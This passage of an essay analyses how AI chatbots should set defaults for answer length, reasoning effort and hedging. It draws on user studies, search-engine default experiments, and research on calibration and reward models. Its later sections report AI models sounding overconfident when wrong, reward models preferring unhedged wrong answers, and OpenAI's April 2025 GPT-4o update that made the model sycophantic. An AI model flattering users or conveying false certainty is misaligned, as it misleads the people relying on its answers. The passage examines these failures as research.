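Plotting the average rating at each length wouldn't show whether each user's preferences have a single peak. If half of users want 100 words and half want 1,000, the average may have two peaks even though each user has only one.

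### One answer at five lengths

A better test would show people the same answer at several lengths. An editor could write versions of 25, 75, 200, 500 and 1,200 words, check each for errors, and keep the format the same. Participants would then rank all five.

There are 120 possible rankings of five lengths, and 16 of them have a single peak. In a single-peaked ranking, the last choice must be the shortest or the longest version, the next-to-last must be at one end of the remaining four, and so on, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 possibilities. A person ranking at random would produce a single-peaked ranking 13% of the time. *On the Likelihood of Single-Peaked Preferences* (Lackner and Lackner, 2015) studies the chance that all the rankings in a group are single-peaked. That chance is considerably higher in a model where people's rankings tend to resemble one another than in one where every ranking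 is random.

Careless mistakes can also make people with single-peaked preferences fail the test. Suppose someone prefers the versions in order from shortest to longest but swaps two neighbors in the ranking by mistake. In three of the four possible cases, they will appear to have a second peak. But someone whose true order is 200, 75, 500, 25 and 1,200 words can make any one such swap and still pass. The test would therefore overstate how common two peaks are among people who want very short or very long answers. Having participants rank some sets twice would show how often they make mistakes.

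Asking people to name their favorite length would be quicker, but *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) warns that one answer on a numerical scale reveals little about the preferences behind it. The paper develops an index to check whether a person's survey answers are compatible with any single-peaked preferences.

### Differences between users and between requests

The same person may want one line for a quick fact and a full page for a travel plan. Suppose user A prefers a length setting of 1 for facts and 7 for plans, while user B prefers 3 and 9. Each asks for facts as often as plans.

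| Policy | Settings | Average squared miss |
|---|---|---|
| One shared setting | 5 | 10 |
| One setting for each user | 4 for A, 6 for B | 9 |
| One setting for each kind of request | 2 for facts, 8 for plans | 1 |
| One for each user and kind of request | 1 and 7 for A, 3 and 9 for B | 0 |

Nine-tenths of the spread in this example comes from differences between requests, so a model that adapts to the question does far better than one that learns each user's average. Treating a request for a fact as a request for a plan, or the reverse, gives an average squared miss of 37, so adapting to the question beats using each user's exact average as long as the model misclassifies fewer than 22% of requests.

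If A's favorites were 1 and 3 and B's were 7 and 9, personalizing would be better by the same margin. A company that ignored the request could mistake A for a user with two peaks, since A is often happy with 1 or 7 but never with 4.

Some tests of AI models assume that the request determines the right length. Wang, Zeng and colleagues asked annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of over 40,000 comparisons, to judge verbosity relative to the length the prompt calls for. The dataset can't show how much people's tastes differ, because Wang and colleagues kept only the three judgments that agreed most for each comparison and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart.

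In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) introduced YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a short answer, such as a question about the capital of Australia or a request for a one-line command. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that was still correct and clear, then counted how many extra characters 76 models produced. The typical excess varied about tenfold between models. The results show that many models fail to adapt their length to easy questions, but they don't measure how much users mind. Borisov and colleagues also revised or removed prompts when people disagreed about the minimal answer, so the remaining prompts are ones where tastes matter least.

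The Arena votes suggest that the preference for longer answers varies with both the user and the request. Fradkin and colleagues summarized each prompt with three scores. When one of these scores was a standard deviation higher, the longer answer's win rate rose from 60% to 66%. That is a shift of about 0.27 on their model's scale, where the standard deviation between users is 0.30. However, they treated every vote as if it came from a different person, so the 0.30 may include day-to-day changes in one person's taste.

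They also simulated a service that picks the best of ten models' answers. Knowing the user's tastes accounted for 69% of the benefit, and the prompt accounted for the rest. This seems to favor personalization, though the tastes included emoji, links and tables as well as length, and the simulation assumed that users' tastes never change.

PRISM is more informative on this point because it followed people through about six conversations each. Chen and colleagues found that length mattered more when the prompt was longer or the topic was controversial. They also found that participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points. A better model of what people in general like improved them by 1.11 points. Differences between people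 in their tastes for length therefore seem to persist, but six conversations are too few to measure them well.

Both studies estimate how strongly people favor longer answers, not how long they want answers to be, so neither provides real numbers for the table.

### GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-5.6 Sol

In May 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default model in ChatGPT and promised tighter answers for everyone. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) reports 30.2% fewer words, but only for one example, a reply to someone who wanted a talkative coworker to be quiet. OpenAI preferred the shorter reply but conceded that the older model's was more complete, especially on what not to do.

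In August, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol "adapts its level of detail to the question". The model was meant to answer quick questions directly and write more for planning or research. In one example, a cyclist asks whether they can ride to San Francisco's Ocean Beach without getting soaked, and GPT-5.6 Sol's first reply is less than half as long as GPT-5.5 Instant's.

In the example with users A and B, cutting the shared setting by 30%, from 7 to 4.9, reduces the average squared miss from 14 to 10. Another 30% cut would raise the average to 12.5. No shared setting can bring it below 10, but adapting length to the request can bring it down to 1. Real models already vary their length somewhat, so the difference in practice is smaller.

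OpenAI chose the examples itself, and they don't show how often GPT-5.6 Sol's replies are the right length. The model's reply to the cyclist also omits a warning about high surf and rip currents that GPT-5.5 Instant's reply included. Leaving it out saves most riders time but could matter a great deal to one who planned to swim.

### Real and apparent second peaks

A user may prefer either a very short or a very long answer to the same request over one of medium length. A programmer with a broken command might like a corrected line to paste in, or a full explanation of how the command works. Three paragraphs would take time to read without teaching them enough to fix the next problem themselves.

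A settings menu that accepts only one value would hide whether a user's preferences over length have a single peak. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) considers requiring people to report single-peaked preferences even if they don't have them, and calls the merits debatable because some people would have to misreport what they want.

Other second peaks may have nothing to do with length. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of about 137,000 votes on French answers, notes that longer answers tend to contain more lists and bold text. Suppose a model writes short and long answers in prose but puts medium ones in bullet points. A user who hates bullet points will rank the medium answer last because of its format. Companies also change length and format together. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes release notes in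 which OpenAI promises "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses". If users liked that update, it would be hard to tell which change they liked.

Some of the apparent demand for longer answers is probably demand for useful details. Participants in PRISM perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. In *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, models trained further on people's preferences wrote longer answers, which people tended to prefer. But once the researchers controlled for length, the strongest predictor of ratings was how specific the answer was.

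Differences in quality can even create what looks like a peak. *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual study, found that people tended to prefer the longer of two answers. This preference strengthened as the gap in length grew to 100 words, then weakened. The researchers suspected that the longest answers contained gibberish, though those answers may also have exceeded the length people liked best.

### Length and warmth together

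If users care about more than one setting, there may be no majority winner, even when every user has a single favorite combination. Suppose three users care about length and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Their favorite combinations, with length first, are (2, 5), (5, 2) and (8, 8), and each user likes a combination less the further it is from their favorite. The median is 5 for both length and warmth.

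| Length and warmth | Distance from (2, 5) | Distance from (5, 2) | Distance from (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| (4, 4) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| (3, 6) | 1.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| (9, 3) | 7.3 | 4.1 | 5.1 |

Two of the three users would vote to replace (5, 5) with (4, 4). Two would then vote for (3, 6) over (4, 4), and two for (9, 3) over (3, 6). These three majority votes would leave all three users worse off than they were at (5, 5).

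Charles Plott showed in 1967 that with more than one dial, a majority winner exists only in rare cases. Roughly, each user's peak has to be balanced by another user's peak in exactly the opposite direction from the winner. In 1976, Richard McKelvey proved that when users judge by distance, as here, and no winner exists, a series of majority votes can lead from any combination of settings to any other. A company could create such a series by repeatedly testing two versions of a model and adopting the more popular one. A majority would prefer each update to the version before it, but together the updates could leave every user worse off.

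When each dial is set at its own median, (5, 5), no majority wants to change length alone or warmth alone. The rule also remains strategy-proof if the company asks users for their peak on each dial. Both guarantees require that a user's favorite length not depend on the warmth, as it does for someone who enjoys a friendly tone only in long answers.

Even when each dial is set to its median, a majority may want to change both at once, as the vote for (4, 4) shows. With three dials, everyone may want a change. Suppose each of three users wants 9 on a different dial (length, warmth or emoji) and 0 on the other two. All three medians are 0, which leaves every user 9 steps from their favorite. They would all prefer 3 on every dial, which is about 7.3 steps from each favorite in a straight line.

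### Does discussion help?

Discussion can bring people's preferences closer to a single line. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, studied Deliberative Polls, in which ordinary citizens read about an issue and discuss it in groups. They measured how close participants' rankings of policies came to being single-peaked along a common line, before and after deliberation. The rankings came closer afterward, especially on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Agreement on the best policy did not generally increase, so it alone cannot explain the change.

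A panel that discussed a chatbot's answers might similarly learn to separate disagreements about detail from disagreements about bullet points. This would strengthen the case for using the panel's median preference more than the case for using the median of all users, who judge answers without discussion and often in seconds.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could use PRISM for a first test of whether preferences over length have a single peak, because its participants rated several answers to the same prompt. They could take any three answers of different lengths and count how often the medium-length one scored lowest. If length made no difference, this would happen about a third of the time. A much lower share would support a single peak, and a higher one would suggest that many people prefer both the shortest and longest answers to the one in between. The answers came from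 different models, so differences in quality would make the result less clear.

The five-length test would give a clearer answer, especially if participants ranked answers to the same requests. Otherwise, someone who seems to like long answers may just be asking harder questions. With 300 people and 40 shared requests, for instance, researchers could estimate how much of the variation in favorite length comes from the person, from the request, and from the combination of the two. They could then repeat the test with each model's usual formatting to see whether bullet points create extra peaks.

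If nearly everyone has a single peak for a given request, and preferred length varies mostly with the kind of request, the company could set the default for each kind at the median preferred length. If preferred length varies mostly from person to person, the company should personalize. If many people want either one line or a full answer, the model could give the one line and offer the rest.

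## Whether users change the settings they are given

A poor default does less harm when more users change it. AI companies could count how many do, but they have published little. The best evidence on why people keep a default comes from experiments outside AI, especially on search engines.

### How many people chose a reasoning model?

A reasoning model works through a problem before answering, so it is slower but better at hard questions. Until August 2025, ChatGPT users mostly had to select one from a menu. GPT-5 then introduced a router, which chose a fast model or a reasoning model for each question. Within days, Altman announced that the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. Willison (2025) quoted the figures as a sign that few people had used the menu to upgrade from GPT-4o.

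Few people switched to a reasoning model on a typical day. The daily share was 7% among Plus subscribers, but the share who ever switched may have been higher. If everyone who used reasoning models did so one day in five, 35% of subscribers used them. The difference between free users and subscribers doesn't measure how willing each group was to change the default, because free users had less access to reasoning models and may have known less about them.

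The router may not have caused all of the increase. In the same week, OpenAI was doubling Plus subscribers' usage limits for GPT-5 and planning to make it easier to turn on reasoning manually, according to an announcement that Willison reproduced. The router had also failed for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" and may have led some people to ask for more thinking themselves.

Many free users may simply have preferred fast answers. In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending questions to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to Go, a cheap plan, though both groups could still select one. The company said feedback showed these users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a report that the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning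 could take minutes. OpenAI also had a financial motive, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* emphasizes. A share below 1% could mean that free users were content with the fast model or that they didn't know there was another one.

### Style presets, saved instructions and model menus

*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Nerdy, one of ChatGPT's style presets, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses before OpenAI retired it. If all seven alternatives to the default style had been equally popular, together they would have made up 17.5% of responses, and the default 82.5%. But the other alternatives may have been more or less popular than Nerdy, and the share of responses isn't the same as the share of users, because heavy users generate more responses.

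The same investigation found that a preset can affect people who never select it, including those who keep the default. While training the Nerdy style, OpenAI had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about goblins and other creatures. The habit then spread to answers outside that style, and those answers contained a third of all mentions of goblins in ChatGPT.

Much less is known about custom instructions. *Offscript* (2025), which tests whether models follow such instructions, notes that researchers have paid little attention to how people use them. Its examples come from Reddit, and people who post their instructions there are unlikely to be typical users.

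*The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) examines how personalization changes a model's answers. For the study, 400 ChatGPT users opened their settings and copied any custom instructions into a survey, but the paper does not report how many people use them. The survey also invited people without instructions to write some before copying them, so a count of the responses could overstate ordinary use.

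ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores facts and preferences from conversations, provides indirect evidence. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined 7,051 memory updates and found that users directly requested only 4.64% of them, while ChatGPT made the rest automatically. This suggests that people rarely tell the model to remember something, but many of the updates may have had nothing to do with how users wanted it to answer.

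A large public university's chatbot started every conversation with GPT-4o and offered other models in a menu. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) surveyed 116 people who used both this chatbot and ChatGPT. Of these, 78.4% knew they could switch models in the university's chatbot, and 41.4% had done so at least once. If everyone who had switched was among those who knew, 37% knew they could switch but never had, and 22% didn't know.

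Among respondents who knew about the menu, 53% had switched models. If the university had told everyone about it, and the newly informed had behaved like those who already knew, the share who had ever switched would have risen only from 41% to 53%. The increase might have been even smaller, because people who are interested in other models are more likely to find the menu themselves. Not knowing about the menu therefore explains less than half of the failure to switch in this group, though the respondents were volunteers and choosing a model is different from choosing an answer length.

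### Claude Code's effort setting

Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, lets users choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Higher effort generally produces better work, but it takes longer and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, explains that the company had set the default to high in February, but some users found the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium and gave the reason in a message inside the product.

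Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic responded by making the effort setting easier to notice, with startup messages and an on-screen selector, but "most users retained the medium effort default". On April 7, after more complaints, it restored high effort as the default for the models then available. Users had told the company they would rather start with more intelligence and choose less effort for simple tasks.

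Anthropic doesn't report how many people kept medium effort, or whether those who complained were among them. People may have disliked medium but been too passive to change it, or most may have been satisfied while a vocal minority was not. To tell which, we would need to know how many people chose medium when the default was high. If hardly anyone did, most of those who later stayed on medium did so because of the default.

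Users also had other reasons to think the model had become worse. Anthropic's head of Claude Code told Fortune (2026) that in early February the company had introduced "adaptive thinking", which lets the model decide how much to reason. From March 26 to April 10, a bug made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning in some sessions. A programmer who noticed only that the tool had become unreliable couldn't easily tell that the effort setting was partly to blame, and so might not have known to change it.

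On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt that limited final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more detail, and limited text between the model's actions to 25 words. The company had tested the instruction for weeks without seeing any harm. Performance then fell by 3% on one of a broader set of tests, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. Users could see that the answers were shorter, but probably few knew to ask for longer ones, since even Anthropic's earlier tests had missed the effect on code quality.

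### Search engines: preference or inattention?

People who keep a default may prefer it or may never think about it. *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to distinguish between these two reasons. The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop computer users, nearly all of whom searched with Google, and recorded their searches for about two months after the experiment began.

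In one experiment, researchers asked a group of Google users which search engine they wanted as their default, then helped them set it. They paid a second group, usually $10, to use Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a default. They offered a third group $10 to make Bing the default for two days and didn't remind them to switch back afterward.

| What the researchers did with Google users | Bing's share of searches near the end |
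|---|---|
| Asked them to choose without first trying Bing | 2.5% |
| Paid them to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Paid them to make Bing the default for two days, then left them alone | 40% |

The percentages include people who refused the payment. The first row shows that most Google users stayed with Google because they preferred it, or thought they did. Only 1.2% chose Bing when they had to decide. The percentage in the second row is higher because some people liked Bing better than they had expected, while others got used to it.

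The third row shows what happens when nobody asks. Part of the difference from the second row is due to more people in the third group accepting the offer, which lasted only two days. Among those who made the change, Bing's share near the end was 46% in the third group and 35% in the second. But people in the second group had to be willing to use Bing for two weeks, so they probably liked it more to begin with, and the 11-point gap may understate the effect of not asking.

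In the third group, Bing's share among those who made the change fell from 100% to 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. When asked why they had stayed, 42% of those still using Bing said that they had forgotten to switch back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing. So a large minority of those who stayed apparently did so despite preferring Google, which they had used for years and knew how to return to.

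Allcott and colleagues used the results to estimate that switching took negligible effort but that 34% of users were persistently inattentive. If chatbot users resemble them, and inattention is unrelated to the length people want, the company should choose the default as if users couldn't change it, because attentive users will get what they want whatever the default is and the others will keep what they are given. For the seven users in the earlier examples, a default of 2 would then leave an expected total miss of 6.1 steps (34% of 18). The median, 3, would leave 5.8 (34% of 17), although more users would change it than would change a default of 2.

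Participants in the experiment chose between two search engines, one much better known than the other, rather than adjusting the amount of something. They were also younger and better educated than the average American adult. But the experiment measured what people did over two months, which no published study of chatbot settings has matched.

### Do extreme defaults make more people opt out?

A very bad default does limited damage if people soon change it, as they do in Carroll and colleagues' model, but inattentive users never consider changing it. In simulations by Allcott and colleagues, making Bing the default in every browser raised its market share by 39 percentage points and cost users the equivalent of $73 each per year, because many would keep using it despite strongly preferring Google.

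The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its search results. These participants rated Bing lower, and its share of their searches fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the fall was not statistically significant. The true fall could have been as large as 9 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out that users respond moderately to quality.

Studies of numerical settings provide some evidence that people resist extreme defaults. In an experiment at the OECD's offices in Paris, Brown and colleagues lowered the default thermostat temperature in winter. Employees chose lower settings as a result, but a one-degree cut reduced those settings more than a two-degree cut did. Opting out was very easy, since employees could feel the difference and turn a dial on the wall. Haggag and Paci found that higher suggested tips on the payment screens of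 New York taxis raised the amounts people gave, but also increased the share who left no tip by card. That reaction would worry an AI company, because a user annoyed by the default may stop using the product instead of changing the setting.

A default can also raise some people's choices and lower others'. Altmann, Falk and colleagues (2014), in *Defaults and Donations*, varied the suggested amounts on an online fundraising platform. Whichever amount was suggested became the most common donation, but the total raised stayed the same, because some people gave more than they otherwise would have and others gave less. A company that checked only the average length of the answers users received could likewise conclude that its default had no effect, even though the default had moved many users away from the lengths they would have chosen.

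Donors could also add a contribution to the platform itself, and higher defaults did raise the amounts given. A plausible reason is that people had a rough idea of how much they wanted to give to charity but had never thought about how much to give a website. If so, defaults may influence users most on settings they have never considered, such as hedging, and least on settings where they already know what they like.

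Researchers disagree about how much defaults and similar nudges affect behavior. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues found that nudges worked on average, and that changing how options are arranged, for instance by setting a default, worked better than giving people information. Maier and colleagues replied that journals tend to publish successful experiments, and that the evidence for an average effect disappeared after they corrected for this bias. Their reply is a good reason to distrust any standard figure for the power of defaults. Publication bias is less of a concern for a large experiment like the one on search engines, whose researchers registered their analysis plan in advance.

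### Why people stay, and what would help

People may keep a default through inertia, when they know what they want and how to get it but put off the change or forget. Madrian and Shea found in 2001 that many American workers whose employer automatically enrolled them in a pension plan kept the default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. Such effects can fade. Carroll and colleagues found that the gap in pension enrollment they studied narrowed over several years. A company can help users change a setting sooner by putting the control next to the answer or reminding them at a convenient moment. Telling them again that the control exists won't help much, since they already know.

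Others keep the default because they take it as advice. When OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking modes for GPT-5, Sam Altman said that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. A user with no strong opinion could reasonably follow that recommendation. In laboratory experiments, Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025) found that people were more likely to follow a default than equally informative advice. How readily they followed a default depended on how well informed they were and whether the person who set it shared their interests.

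Users can judge whether to keep a default only if the company tells them how it chose it. They have good reason to keep a setting that produced the best results in tests, but much less reason to keep one that saves the company computing power. Claude Code's message about medium effort may have encouraged some users to change the setting by telling them about it, and discouraged others by giving Anthropic's reasons for leaving it alone.

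Some users keep the default because they don't know the control exists. This is the easiest cause to fix, because a single notice can be enough. It probably isn't the main reason most people stayed on medium effort in Claude Code, because Anthropic displayed so many notices, and it explains only part of the behavior in the university survey. It may matter more in ChatGPT, where the controls are inside a settings menu.

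People may also know that a setting exists without knowing what they would get by changing it. Most of the Google users who chose Google had little experience of Bing. Among those who accepted $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they next had a free choice. Allcott and colleagues therefore simulated a policy of making Bing the default at first and asking people to choose later. In the simulation, Google lost 15 percentage points of market share, while users were about as well off as before. A chatbot could give new users short answers for one week and longer ones for the next, then ask which they preferred. This would take more patience than a menu, but users would have tried both options before choosing.

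### Typing "shorter"

Chatbot users can opt out of a default by asking, an option that search engines and pension plans don't offer. Someone who gets five paragraphs can type "shorter" and have two a few seconds later, without knowing that any setting exists. It therefore matters less if users don't know about the settings menu.

A user who asks for a shorter answer has already received the long one, and the request may not carry over to the next conversation. To make the preference last, a ChatGPT user can open the settings, select Personalization, check that customization is on and write an instruction, according to an OpenAI help page.

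Suppose that typing "shorter" takes five seconds and saving an instruction takes a minute. Saving the instruction takes less time overall from the thirteenth conversation onward. But typing "shorter" is quicker on any particular day, which removes the pressure to save the instruction, so a user who thinks only about the current conversation may keep typing it for years.

Sliders can reduce this repetition. In a small study, *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025), participants could adjust the tone and length of answers with a panel of controls, and said this spared them some repeated prompting. Several wanted separate settings for each chat or type of conversation. One suggested placing the length control near the text box, which would make a lasting change almost as easy as a typed request.

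Automatic memory could also turn repeated requests into a lasting preference. If someone has asked for shorter answers in six conversations, the model could start with a short one in the seventh, or offer to save the setting. Offering to save it is safer, because those six conversations may all have been about simple questions.

### What logs could show

A company could measure how much the default affects users' choices by randomly giving new users different starting settings and checking which settings they use months later. Suppose that after three months, 80% of those who started on medium length still use it, but only 30% of those who started on short or long have switched to medium. About half of the users who started on medium would then be using it only because they started there. If the figures were 35% and 30%, the default would have little effect.

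The company should include some extreme starting settings and count every way of opting out, not just menu changes. If users opt out much more often when the default is further from what they want, those it suits worst are protecting themselves. If distance makes little difference, many users are stuck with a setting that suits them very badly.

The company could add more groups to learn why people keep the setting they are given. It could tell one group that the control exists and give another the same message plus a button beside each answer. Any extra switching in the second group would show how much the effort of finding the menu matters. It could tell a third group about the control and add that their setting was picked at random, which would remove any implied advice. A fourth group could try each setting for a week before choosing.

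Existing records could answer part of the question without an experiment. For Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, tens of thousands of Americans shared about 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. Researchers could count how often people asked for shorter or longer answers, and how many had to keep asking. They could also check whether requests for shorter answers became rarer, and requests for more detail more common, after OpenAI introduced the terser GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026. OpenAI has the means to do this too. It and the economist David Deming have already analyzed 1.5 million conversations using methods meant to protect users' privacy.

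Developers can't tell from conversations how many users were dissatisfied but never said so. Requiring a random sample of users to choose a setting would help, but only if they could try the alternatives first. If Allcott and colleagues had only asked Google users to choose a search engine, they would have seen 1.2% switch to Bing and missed the many who liked it once they had used it.

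## Whether what users like is what serves them

People who try a setting learn whether they enjoy it, but they can enjoy one that leaves them with false beliefs or leads them into bad decisions. This problem affects the median, the mean, the opt-out count and personalization, because all of them start from the amount each user likes most. It matters less for answer length, which readers can judge for themselves, than for how much the model hedges or agrees with users.

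### Confidence can be checked

Unlike length, stated confidence can be accurate or inaccurate, because it implies how often the answer will be correct. Anyone who knows the correct answers can check whether a model is calibrated, meaning that it is correct 70% of the time when it expresses 70% confidence, and likewise at every other level.

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. A user can act on its answer or spend 10 minutes looking up the question, which always gives the right answer. Acting on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes if the question is minor and 100 minutes if it is important.

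| What the model conveys | Minor question | Important question | Expected cost of one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | Act on it: 6 minutes | Act on it: 30 minutes | 36 minutes |
| Nothing but doubt | Look it up: 10 minutes | Look it up: 10 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 70% confidence | Act on it: 6 minutes | Look it up: 10 minutes | **16 minutes** |

Users can decide how much checking the stakes justify only if the model gives them a specific level of confidence, such as "70%". When a model always sounds certain, users who trust it never check its answers. When it expresses only doubt, users ignore it and look everything up.

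A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer is calibrated if 70% of its answers are right, but its users still can't tell which ones are wrong. Suppose it could sort its answers into two equal groups, one 95% likely to be right and the other 45% likely. Users would look up only the doubtful half, and the expected time lost would fall from 16 minutes to 13. Researchers call this ability discrimination and often measure it with a score called AUC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The split in this example scores about 0.8.

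The amount of doubt an answer should convey therefore depends on the model's accuracy, not on users' preferences. The wording is a matter of taste, and "about 70%", "probably" and "worth checking" might all do. Users can also reasonably differ about when a warning is worth reading. In the example, looking up the answer to a minor question is worthwhile only if the chance of error is above 50%, while for an important question 10% is enough. Someone who asks only minor questions could turn off warnings on answers that are more likely right than wrong, as long as they know that an answer without a warning could still have a nearly 50% chance of being wrong.

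Users' preferences should guide a model's wording only as long as readers still take the right amount of doubt from it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) reports an experiment in which bilingual people saw hard trivia questions with the opening of a model's answer, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They were more likely to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart. A literal translation of a hedge can therefore convey less doubt than the original.

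### What people infer from an answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely readers' confidence in a model's answers matches the model's own. They took the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They showed people the question and the model's explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In all, 301 people in the United States judged 40 questions each.

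The models' own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' normal explanations scored only 0.59 to 0.60. These readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and its wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure". People were more confident in the answers when the wording was surer and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who asks for longer answers may therefore trust the model more without being any better at spotting its mistakes.

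Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at judgments where the wording matched the model's confidence. People's estimates of whether the model was right became better calibrated and better at picking out errors, but their own answers to the questions did not improve. When they gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. They had only their own knowledge to fall back on, and wording that accurately conveys a model's doubt is most useful to people who can look things up.

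The hedges that models produce unprompted are a poor guide to their errors. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, asked five models that anyone can download 142 factual questions. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers also asked each question with a key detail missing, such as which chief it was about. The models asked for clarification or declined a third of the time and otherwise guessed. Their error rate rose from 39% to 52%, but they hedged wrong answers hardly more often. The instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged hedging, though more hedging alone would not have made it a better guide to errors. If a company adds hedges to every answer or removes them all, users lose even this weak signal.

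### When hedges help

Hedges in the right places can help users catch a model's mistakes. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed recorded puzzle sessions to 210 people. In each session, a person described a piece and an AI model chose and placed one out of that person's sight. With the model's original messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and could not tell them from right ones. When the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and, only where they knew the model had erred, a hedge, participants accepted 36% of wrong placements and still accepted 74% of right ones.

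A real model can't detect exactly where it has erred. When Poelitz and colleagues placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely predicted its mistakes, participants deferred to the hedges but didn't make better decisions. The researchers conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good.

Some displays of uncertainty can make people less careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual tokens, the words and word fragments a model produces, made people agree with the AI more but did not seem to help them detect errors. A display that showed uncertainty about relations within the answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. Users might well like such a display and rate it highly while checking less because of it.

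People also give up their doubts when an AI model offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found in three studies that participants replaced "I don't know" with answers that were more often wrong, and felt more confident. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought advice less and answered more accurately, but payment did not measurably weaken the advice's effect on their willingness to say "I don't know".

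### How ratings reward certainty

Raters who can't tell which answers are wrong can't reward a model for expressing doubt about those answers. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people gave chatbots' correct answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 and incorrect ones 3.62. Even when people notice a difference in accuracy, that may not determine which answers they like. Participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* rated invented answers as less accurate than genuine ones but still found them more satisfying than refusals.

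Reward models show a similar pattern. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that all the reward models it tested preferred direct wrong answers to hedged ones. When a correct answer contained a hedge, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such rewards would teach a model to stop hedging, including when it is wrong.

It is unclear how much of a model's overconfidence comes from users' tastes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that reward models score hedged statements below plain ones, and takes this as a sign that the human ratings are biased against uncertainty. But *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and AI judges often depart from human preferences, and did so in more than half of its tests for vagueness and jargon. A company should therefore check that its reward model matches what users prefer before it blames them for an overconfident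 model.

The problem remains even when the raters are experts. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analyzed 26,804 votes by at least 736 clinicians on pairs of medical answers. The clinicians, who did not know which models had written the answers, also scored the answers from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. The most popular model failed on harmlessness (a score of −1 or lower) in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 7.2% for the second most popular. Different models answered different cases, so these figures can't show which model is safer.

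The individual votes are more informative, because the same clinician scored both answers. Clinicians chose the answer they considered less safe in only 4% of about 5,200 such votes. In another 42%, they scored the two answers as equally safe, so safety could not have decided the vote. The preferred answers tended to be longer. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first three surface features, though an unclear or incomplete answer could harm a patient.

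So clinicians rarely voted for dangerous responses, but their votes often gave no information about safety. The scores are also opinions about texts, and nobody followed patients to see what happened to them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what can happen when a company follows users' immediate reactions. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular, and the weight on each signal shapes the finished model. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal,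 which had been holding sycophancy in check.

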